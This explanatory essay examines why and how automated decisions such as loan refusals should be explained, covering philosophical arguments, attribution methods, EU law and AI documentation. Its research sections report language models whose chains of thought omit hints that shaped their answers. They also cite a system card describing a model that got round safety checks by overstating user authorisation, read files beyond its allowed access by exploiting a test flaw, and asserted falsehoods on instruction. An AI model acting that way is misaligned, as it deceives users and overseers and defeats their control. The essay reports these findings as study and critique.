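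Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need more than evidence that something has gone wrong. Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, although he was qualified. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and without the employer's reasons for using the test, they would probably not realise that they had anything to complain about.

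Providing useful explanations is a more serious problem. A simple explanation may omit what matters, an accurate one may be too difficult for most people, and one tailored to each person may be too expensive. Vredenburgh proposes general descriptions of the rules, together with free experts who help people use them, much as caseworkers do in welfare offices. A general description helped people correct mistakes made by an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned more in some weeks than they had. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case. The decorator's income is also irregular, and she might spot a similar flaw in a published lending rule.

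Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one. They argue that the most popular versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, also doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people have moral reasons to want, and recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes.

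These objections threaten Vredenburgh's argument because it makes necessity a condition of the right. If audits protected applicants better than explanations did, the right would not meet that condition. Vredenburgh can reply that an audit of a bank's overall results may miss one applicant's incorrect income figure, and that people can't use an appeals process well if they don't know whether to appeal. But Vredenburgh also approves of how US discrimination law requires employers to justify a practice only after a suspicious statistical pattern is found, which gives audits a large role. How many errors explanations reveal that audits miss is an empirical question.

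### Publicity and legitimate power

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, shift attention from the applicant to the public. They value transparency because it lets people assess whether algorithmic decisions are justified. Explaining a single refusal does little to help people assess this. If the bank tells the decorator that irregular income lowered her score, it takes for granted that lenders should judge people by how regular their income is.

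Loi and colleagues would instead have the bank publish the model's goal, how its designers made that goal measurable, and how well the model performs. They would also have the bank prove that it applies the same model to everyone. The designers might, for example, have defined a good borrower as someone who misses no more than two payments in three years. Critics could then argue about whether that definition is reasonable.

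No model predicts perfectly, so a bank that uses one will refuse some people who would have repaid. Loi and colleagues argue that these refusals can still be just. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea that fair institutions, consistently applied, make their results fair, and they treat the algorithm as such an institution. They also consider an applicant who accepts the model in general but asks for an exception. Granting it for an arbitrary reason would deny other applicants equal respect, and granting it to everyone who asked would defeat the model's purpose.

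Design publicity gives individuals too little protection against ordinary mistakes. If the loan officer mistyped the decorator's income, the bank could publish everything Loi and colleagues ask for and still refuse her because of the false figure. They say that design publicity has a different purpose from individual explanations, and they don't claim that it achieves what those explanations are for. That answers the objection, but it also means their proposal covers only part of what people need from transparency.

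In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) makes the stronger claim that publicity is part of what makes power legitimate. Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify power. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it, and the community must be able to check both.

Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. Because no one can establish that this person is a constable, Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. On this account, transparency is part of legitimate power, much as hearing both sides is part of a fair trial. It is therefore neither a separate tool nor a separate good.

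A critic could object that Lazar confuses being treated as an equal with knowing it. A secretive agency that treats like cases alike seems to treat people equally, whether or not they can tell. Lazar replies that social relations consist partly in how the people involved understand them, so people who cannot tell whether they have equal standing do not have it. Lazar also compares a community's authorisation of power to consent, and consent is doubtful when people don't know what they are consenting to.

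The reply is more convincing for governments than for banks, because customers have not authorised banks in the same sense. But Lazar's concern extends to private companies. A vendor that sold the same scoring model to most of a country's banks would have far more power over borrowers than any loan officer has.

### When an explanation would change nothing

Suppose an independent auditor has examined the bank's refusal to lend to the decorator and found nothing wrong. The decorator's data are correct, the model is as accurate and fair as any available, and an appeal would fail. She has since taken a salaried job and will never apply for a loan again. The bank could easily explain its decision, but the explanation would not change anything for her or anyone else.

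| Why transparency matters | Does the bank still owe her an explanation? |
|---|---|
| It supports other principles (Turilli and Floridi) | Only if another principle, such as accountability, still depends on it |
| It leads to knowledge, which is good in itself (Hayes) | Yes, though a competing duty could easily outweigh this one |
| It respects rational agents (the Kantian view) | Yes, because she can judge the reasons even if she cannot use them |
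| It enables informed self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | Probably, because the right protects a general interest and does not depend on each use of it |
| It lets the public judge the model (Loi and colleagues) | Not a personal one, but she should be able to read the published case for the model |
| It is part of legitimate power (Lazar) | The bank owes an explanation of its system mainly to the community, of which she is a member |

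The Kantian view most clearly supports the claim that transparency is good in itself. Many people would think it contemptuous of the bank to withhold reasons that it could easily give. But that reaction is weak evidence, because reasons are usually useful in ordinary life, and people may find it hard to set this aside when they imagine a case where reasons are not useful.

The case also depends on the decorator not knowing that an appeal would fail. The auditor knows this, but without reasons from the bank or grounds to trust the auditor, the decorator cannot tell whether the bank has made a mistake. Vredenburgh notes that UK common law offers a similar justification for requiring public bodies to give reasons, which is that people need them to know whether they have grounds for appeal. A bank that explained only the refusals it believed to be mistaken would not explain the mistakes it had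 failed to notice. Even someone who values transparency only as a means therefore has good reason to support a general duty to explain.

The views differ more sharply over whether something else, such as an audit, could replace explanations. If audits achieved everything explanations are meant to achieve, the bank would have little reason to explain anything under Taylor's outcomes-based approach. A Kantian would object that an auditor cannot show respect to the decorator on the bank's behalf. For Lazar, an audit that the public could not examine would not provide the publicity that the bank's power requires. The most plausible position is that transparency matters mostly for what it makes possible, but that a bank still wrongs people slightly if it refuses to give reasons it could easily give.

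### Privacy, security and gaming

Turilli and Floridi hold that transparency can support privacy, since people can protect their privacy better when they know how an organisation handles their data. They don't say which should take priority when the two conflict.

Hayes suggests asking which option avoids using people merely as means and does them the least harm. The police may refuse to reveal the weaknesses of a number-plate recognition system, because secrecy keeps it effective and probably does not harm the person who asked. Chicago's police scored people by their risk of involvement in gun violence, and publishing their names could have made it hard for them to find work. Where secrecy from the public is justified, Hayes would still require disclosure to an expert agency that can investigate and report. The Kantian view need not be absolute. Plaisance, whom Hayes quotes, warned that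 pursuing transparency without regard to other values can be self-defeating.

The proposal by Loi and colleagues exposes little personal data because it concerns the model, not the people it scores, but it could create security risks. In their example of a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists, the vendor discloses the conditions in which the system works best, such as good lighting. This helps the public judge the system, but an attacker could use the same facts to choose when to arrive.

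Lazar's account can also keep personal files private, since the duty mainly concerns whole decision systems and requires only that explanations be available on demand. But a confidential report to the regulator would not be enough, because any reasonably competent citizen should be able to check that an institution uses its power properly. Lazar allows that overwhelming moral reasons can sometimes justify power that falls short of this standard, but a vendor's wish to keep its model from competitors would hardly be such a reason.

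Gaming raises a different problem, because the explanation itself may change how people behave. Vredenburgh proposes telling people what causes good outcomes, so that they work on those causes rather than on proxies. Suppose the vendor's model rewards applicants who have a landline. Anyone who learns this can install one without becoming more likely to repay. If the bank instead explains that borrowers with three months' savings tend to repay, people who follow the advice may become better borrowers. This only partly solves the problem, because Vredenburgh also wants the bank to disclose its rules, and the landline is one of them. Some indicators predict repayment well only while applicants don't know about them, and for those the bank would have to choose between an accurate score and an honest explanation.

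## What can an explanation of a decision achieve?

Engineers can make a scoring model understandable by building it so simply that people can follow its working directly, which makes it interpretable, or by leaving it as it is and producing a separate account of what it did, which makes it explainable. *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) describes interpretability as a passive property of a system, and says that an explainable system has to do something extra.

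Esposito compares this extra step to the way people give each other reasons. A loan officer who explains a refusal gives the applicant a reason she can understand, without describing what his neurons were doing. For Esposito, the explanation succeeds if she can then respond or object. Esposito even allows it to describe a different process from the one that produced the decision. This is risky, because a bank could satisfy the applicant with a plausible reason that had nothing to do with her score.

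Explanations can also be global, describing how a model behaves in general, or local, explaining a single output. The regulator mainly needs global explanations, and the decorator needs a local one.

### A score worked out by hand

Suppose the vendor replaces its model with one simple enough to calculate by hand, on a new scale:

score = 20 + 0.5 × income in thousands of euros + 3 × years in job − 8 × missed payments

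The bank now approves anyone who scores 60 or more. The decorator earns €50,000 a year, has worked for herself for four years and, according to her file, has missed one payment. Her score is 20 + 25 + 12 − 8 = 49, so the bank refuses her again.

This model is interpretable, and its formula is a global explanation. The bank could explain her result locally by *attribution*, which means comparing her with someone else and dividing the difference in score among the factors. It could compare her with a typical applicant, who might earn €60,000, have five years in the job and have missed no payments.

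| Factor | Decorator | Typical applicant | Points she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €50,000 | €60,000 | 5 |
| Years in job | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Score | 49 | 65 | 16 |

The bank could also give her a *counterfactual* explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval. With an income of €72,000 and everything else the same, she would have scored 60. She would also have scored 60 with no missed payment and one more year in the job.

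Attribution explains why the decorator scored lower than a typical applicant, while a counterfactual describes what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan. The missed payment accounts for half of the 16-point gap, but removing it would raise her score only to 57. If she saw only the attribution, she might spend months getting a mistaken entry off her record and still not get the loan. Income accounts for less than a third of the gap, yet a large enough rise in income would by itself get her the loan.

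Both methods also involve choices that can change the explanation while the model stays the same. Suppose the bank compares her with someone who earns €50,000, has five years in the job and has missed no payments. That person scores 60, and the 11-point gap splits into 3 points for years in the job and 8 for the missed payment, so income is no longer part of the explanation. The bank also has to choose which of many counterfactuals to offer. Waiting four more years would also take her past 60, and she may find that easier than raising her income by 44%.

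She could not learn from either explanation who set the threshold at 60 or whether anyone had checked her payment record. Both methods take the record, the weights and the threshold as given, so if the missed payment belonged to another customer with the same name, the arithmetic would still be correct. She would have to see her file to discover the mistake, and she could not challenge the threshold without the bank's reasons for choosing it.

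### Why large models are harder to explain

This formula always subtracts 8 points for a missed payment. But in models that learn from data, the effect of one factor often depends on another. Suppose the model also subtracts 6 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and less than five years in the job. The decorator's score then falls to 43, and the gap between her and the typical applicant grows to 22 points.

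It is no longer obvious how to divide the gap. If we start with the typical applicant and reduce the years in the job first, the score falls by 3 points, then by another 14 when we add the missed payment. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers the score by 8 points and the years in the job by 9. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages over all possible orders. Here it would assign 5 points to income, 6 to years in the job and 11 to the missed payment. This is a sensible convention, but someone who divided the points differently would not be wrong about the model.

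The work grows quickly with the number of factors. With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations of changed and unchanged values, so software usually has to estimate the averages for larger models. Counterfactuals are easier to check because anyone with access to the model can change a value and run the model again. But a large model has a vast number of counterfactuals, and some describe impossible people, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years in the job.

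In the formula, 3 is the number of points given for each year in the job, but few of the weights in a neural network correspond to anything a banker would recognise. Esposito notes that an input can play a very different role at each layer, which makes it impossible to identify general causal relationships.

Many researchers conclude that they must give up some accuracy to make a model understandable. Esposito disagrees, because an explanation produced after the decision need not simplify the model or reduce its performance. Separate explanations have this advantage because they are independent of the model, but that independence also means they can be wrong about it.

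### Do language models report what drove their answers?

Language models can generate explanations in words, so they may seem to avoid this problem. Many write a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. A bank could use such a model to assess loan applications and send applicants the explanations it produces.

Those reasons would help the decorator only if they were faithful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a standard definition of a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A chain of thought can be unfaithful because it includes considerations that played no part in the answer or leaves out something that did.

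Researchers often test for omissions by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with the hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently affected the answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

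In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six types of hint. In 41,832 runs, the hints influenced 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint for 39.7% of its influenced answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale for 89.9%, the highest. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. This difference matters for the decorator because a bank would probably send her only the final answer.

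The exact percentages may depend on how the cases were classified. Young had earlier applied three methods of classification to the same 10,276 cases and obtained overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The models also differed widely from one another, so a newer one may not behave like those tested.

Other tests alter the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with meaningless filler, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same when filler replaces the reasoning, the model did not need the reasoning to reach it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the chain of thought to test whether they affect what the model writes next.

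Stated reasons can also be tested directly. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, changes the factors that a model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose a language model applied the scoring formula and told the decorator that her missed payment was decisive. The bank could delete the missed payment and rerun the application. The new score of 57 would still lead to a refusal, so the stated reason would fail the test.

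Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a chain of thought mattered. They used small models from the Qwen3 family, mostly on mathematics problems. At each step they had the model finish its answer 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached its original answer. That share is the *value* at that point, and a step's importance, which they call its *advantage*, is the change it makes:

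advantage = value just after the step − value just before it

In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost the same because the model wrote in both that it might have made an error. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, but the other uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model for the task helped a lot with chains that led to wrong answers, but much less with those that led to right ones. These were small models doing mathematics, so the results may not carry over to lending, but they are still evidence against the assumption that a person who can read a chain of thought can tell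 which parts mattered.

Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that chains of thought may remain informative for monitoring even when they are not fully faithful. An engineer who scans thousands of them for signs of misconduct can tolerate some omissions. The decorator, however, receives one explanation and cannot rerun the model to check whether it is true.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

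Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who receives it. Most of the controlled studies concern people in the loan officer's position, who see an AI system's prediction and then make their own decision.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online and randomly gave each 20 cases. Some participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and others judged whether a student would pass a course. All participants saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw a written explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

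The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but they led people to follow the AI's prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. Analyses the team had not planned in advance suggested that more persuasive explanations might slow people down and make it harder for them to tell good predictions from bad ones.

With 40 people in each of eight groups, the experiment could have missed a small improvement. The participants also learned after every case whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the people he refused would have repaid, so he might take longer to notice that convincing explanations were misleading him.

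*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar pattern when people answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose significantly at the last stage, but their accuracy did not. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by always accepting its answer. The reported statistics suggest a sample of only about 27 people, and the one-percentage-point fall in accuracy is too small to show that the explanations did harm.

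Other evidence is more favourable. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI system was unreliable. But it reports that when the AI's decision is right and the explanation is flawed, most people try to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. Marusich and colleagues cite work in which written explanations greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning without changing whether they agreed with it.

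A loan officer may gain more from knowing how far to trust a score than from knowing the reasons for it. In earlier experiments by Marusich and others, people made better decisions when they had information about a prediction's uncertainty than when they had the prediction alone.

The experiments measured how well people judged cases, not whether explanations help applicants find mistakes in unfavourable decisions or win appeals. Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation depends on those benefits, which need to be tested separately.

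### The legal right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about some automated decisions. They can ask whoever controls the processing of their data for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The right covers at least decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

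The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to tell her about the logic involved in the assessment. The agency challenged the order, claiming that it did not have to tell her more because of a protected trade secret.

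In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, then decided that the agency had already provided enough information. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court found clear signs that the agency's information was false, because it showed her as having very good credit although the actual assessment had led to her being refused.

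The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula and the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the agency's account was accurate. The court then asked the EU court what the law required.

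The EU court ruled on 27 February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" and be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of a system does not excuse its operator from explaining it. The court suggested that in a case like CK's, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

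That suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, so the bank might comply by telling the decorator which data it used and that an income of €72,000 would have led to approval. The words "actually applied" also limit Esposito's view of explanation, because a plausible story from a language model would not meet the requirement if the bank had reached its decision in some other way. Under the ruling, the accuracy of the payment record is a matter for another part of Article 15, which lets people see their personal data and find errors to correct.

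Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the right. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal one must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the EU court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. The vendor might therefore still keep its formula from the decorator, but it could not be the sole judge of whether to do so. (Similar conflicts arise over technical documentation.)

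A loan officer's involvement complicates the decorator's claim, because the GDPR refers to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This ruling would probably cover a bank whose officer refuses everyone below the threshold. It is less likely to help the decorator if the officer treats the score as one factor among several.

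Article 86 of the AI Act could fill that gap. It lets people affected by a deployer's decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on certain high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right still applies when a human makes the final decision, so the decorator could ask the bank what part the score played even if the officer had used his own judgement. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

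### Is explicability a misdirected principle?

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) objects to principles that require AI to be explicable. He argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. A parent can reasonably ask a child why she hit her brother, but need not ask her to justify dancing every time she does it. Similarly, a bank should explain why it refused a loan even if no computer was involved, but the moves of a program that plays the board game Go need no justification.

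A general requirement to explain decisions could also prevent useful systems from being used. Robbins describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected them with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins argues that such a program should be judged on its accuracy and cannot cause harm, because an operator without it would have missed the same cases. But he concedes in a footnote that operators might stop trusting their own judgement when the program raises no alarm. This is a serious worry because people in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues followed the AI more often even when it was wrong.

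The "catch" in Robbins's title concerns decisions that do need explaining. Suppose a model refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A person can reject that explanation only if they know that these reasons are unacceptable. But Robbins argues that people who already know which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that banks should not use opaque models for loan decisions.

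The problem with this argument is that people can know which factors are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A bank's staff might agree that income, years in the job and missed payments are all relevant without knowing whether a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 4 points or 8. Machine learning can estimate the weights from past loans. Staff can also recognise an unacceptable reason, such as an applicant's height, without a complete list of acceptable ones. Robbins could reply that once the bank has learned the weights, it can put them in a simple formula and discard the opaque model. This is good advice when the formula predicts about as well as the opaque model, and it favours interpretable models over separate explanations.

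Robbins also thinks that the explanation should go mainly to the person using the system, to give them enough control to take responsibility for the result. An applicant may not know whether her ratio of debt to income justifies a refusal. The EU court, by contrast, treats the GDPR right as a way to help affected people contest decisions. The decorator may be unable to judge the bank's lending policy, but she can tell that she never missed a payment.

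### Does reliability matter more than explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medicine, evidence that a system works matters more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

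London would therefore test a medical AI system on the task it is meant to perform and restrict it to that task. Choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler can lead to deaths if that model misses more disease. London calls a general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no evidence that they benefit patients in some other way.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this preference matters to designers. A highly accurate system will not benefit patients if doctors refuse to use it. This defence depends on what clinicians actually prefer and would weaken if they came to trust well-tested black boxes.

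A well-known pneumonia case supports both sides. A neural network learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. London points out that the prediction was correct for patients who received standard treatment, and would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it to decide who needed that treatment. But testing the model's accuracy on the same hospital records would not have revealed the danger, because the records contained the same pattern. Someone had to see what the model had learned in order to recognise the problem.

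London's argument is also harder to apply to lending than to medicine. A doctor and a patient usually want the same result, whereas the bank can profit from a model that is accurate overall but wrong about the decorator. Reliability is also harder to measure in lending, because a lender finds out whether the people it approves repay, but not whether those it refuses would have. If the model underestimates self-employed people, the bank may never collect the evidence that would show it. An explanation cannot replace that evidence, but it may help a refused applicant supply some of it.

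### Do people hold machines to a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics expect more transparency from machines than from people. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but these may be rationalisations he came up with afterwards. He may have judged the applicant largely by her clothes in the first few seconds without realising it. Nobody requires him to describe the brain processes that led to his decision.

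Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but dispute what form it should take. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by a thing's physical makeup, by its design, or by beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the *intentional stance*. People usually justify their actions in this last way, for example by saying they stayed home because they wanted to save money. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithmic decisions should be similar, and that demanding an explanation of a model's inner workings could keep useful systems out of the fields that most need them.

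Psychological evidence supports part of their diagnosis. The science writer Emma Young (2022) reports research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object more to unexplained algorithms than to unexplained human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that some failures need an explanation in terms of design. They discuss the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability system relied heavily on one sensor, which malfunctioned and led the system to push the nose down. In intentional-stance terms, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply. An engineer could not learn from that description that the system needed protection against the failure of a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can change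 an algorithm far more easily than a brain, and therefore have more responsibility for how it works.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but denies that its hidden processes are equally safe. Human minds developed slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so people have long experience of how they go wrong. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Human judgement is not very safe, given how often lenders have discriminated, but familiar prejudices are easier to look for than unfamiliar ones.

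For the decorator, Zerilli and colleagues are mostly right about the form of explanation, and the EU court also prefers understandable reasons to a complex formula. An accident investigator or a regulator may need much more. There is also a practical reason to expect more from an algorithm than from a loan officer, because the bank can remove the missed payment from the decorator's file and run the model again in seconds, but it cannot make the officer forget what he or she has read and reassess the application from scratch.

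## What must be documented, and who gets to read it?

The bank can rerun the decorator's application without the missed payment only if it has kept her data and the version of the model that scored her. It therefore needs documentation. This can also cover what an explanation of one refusal leaves out, such as where the vendor's borrower records came from and how often the model misjudges self-employed people.

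### Datasheets, cards, audit records and logs

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which they circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where even a simple component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a datasheet, the makers answer questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it.

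The makers have to answer some uncomfortable questions, such as whether the people in the data knew it was being collected and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset. If the vendor had provided an honest datasheet, the bank would have known before it bought the model that most of the borrowers in the records were salaried employees. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets, because they hoped answering the questions would make people think harder about their data.

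A model card describes the trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed one or two pages on who built a model, what they intended it for, how they tested it and where it performs badly. The central requirement is to report results separately for different groups and combinations of groups. In their example of a smile-detection model, the share of mistakes among faces labelled as smiling was much higher for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. A card for the credit model could give separate error rates for self-employed women and salaried men.

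Most people now use AI models through larger products that add instructions, filters, tools and monitoring. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, therefore publish system cards, which cover both the model and the safeguards around it. System cards are much longer than model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages.

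The records of an internal audit show how a company reached its decisions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues describe such an audit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). A dedicated team inside the company defines what the product is for, identifies the people involved, collects documents such as datasheets and model cards, tests the product, and weighs the remaining risks before launch. The team's records include a plan for reducing the risks and a list of ways the product could fail, a practice taken from safety engineering. Internal auditors, unlike outsiders, can examine unreleased models and confidential data. But they work for the company they audit, which usually decides who else may read their findings.

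Software writes logs automatically while a system runs. A log of the decorator's application might contain the time, the data the officer entered, the version of the model, the score and the officer's decision. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems such as the vendor's must be able to keep such logs, and their providers must prepare technical documentation and instructions. The log would show that the calculation included a missed payment, but not whether the decorator had actually missed it.

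| Record | Question it answers | What it might contain in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where did the data come from, and what is it fit for? | Most of the borrowers were salaried employees |
| Model card | How well does the model work, and for whom? | Error rates for self-employed applicants |
| System card | How does the whole product behave, and what did the developer test before release? | How often a chatbot on the bank's website invents facts |
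| Internal audit record | What could go wrong, and what did the company do about it? | A warning about irregular incomes, and the vendor's response |
| Log | What happened in this case? | The decorator's data, the model version and the score of 540 |

### What a reader can learn from a system card

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which blocks fewer. The card dates from 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on 9 November.

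Much of the card reflects badly on Anthropic, which makes it more believable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. In internal monitoring, Anthropic found the model working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean almost 100 per million. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

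The card also helps readers see where a test is weak. Anthropic measured how well a version of the model without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and judged the result inconclusive. The scores were too close to the top of the scale to be informative, and the targets were simulated people.

Readers learn much less about how Anthropic made the model. A single paragraph describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of openly available web content, datasets that are partly public and partly private, and text that other models produced. It names Anthropic's web crawler, the program that collects pages, but it names no datasets and gives no amounts. The table of contents has no heading for the model's size or for the computing power and energy used to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar balance, with about one page on data and training and about 28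 on monitorability, or how well overseers can detect misbehaviour.

Readers also have to take most of the results on trust. Anthropic ran the majority of the tests itself, and most readers cannot repeat them because they have no access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did bring in outside evaluators for some tests. The findings of one, the research organisation METR, were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model was still much worse at AI research than the company's human researchers.

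Even a test that anyone could repeat has limits. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. If the bank were considering Fable 5.1 for its website chatbot, the results in that model's card on invented facts and resistance to malicious instructions would help it decide. But the card's section on bias covers politics, elections and a general question-answering test, so the bank would have to test for itself whether the chatbot gave self-employed customers worse advice about loans.

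### What the law requires, and for whom

Article 53 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. It requires these providers to give different information to three audiences.

The public gets a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train the model. Companies that want to build on the model get enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties, including the type and origin of the training data and the technical requirements for integrating the model. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, and national authorities can ask for more, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, the amount of training data, the computing power and the estimated energy use. Providers of open-source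 models don't have to give this documentation to regulators or to companies building on the model unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary and, like all providers, have a policy for complying with copyright law.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. Its transparency chapter provides a single form for the documentation, with each item marked as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Providers that sign the code agree to keep the form up to date, retain old versions for ten years after the model's release and normally answer downstream companies' requests within 14 days. The code encourages them to consider publishing some of this information but does not require it.

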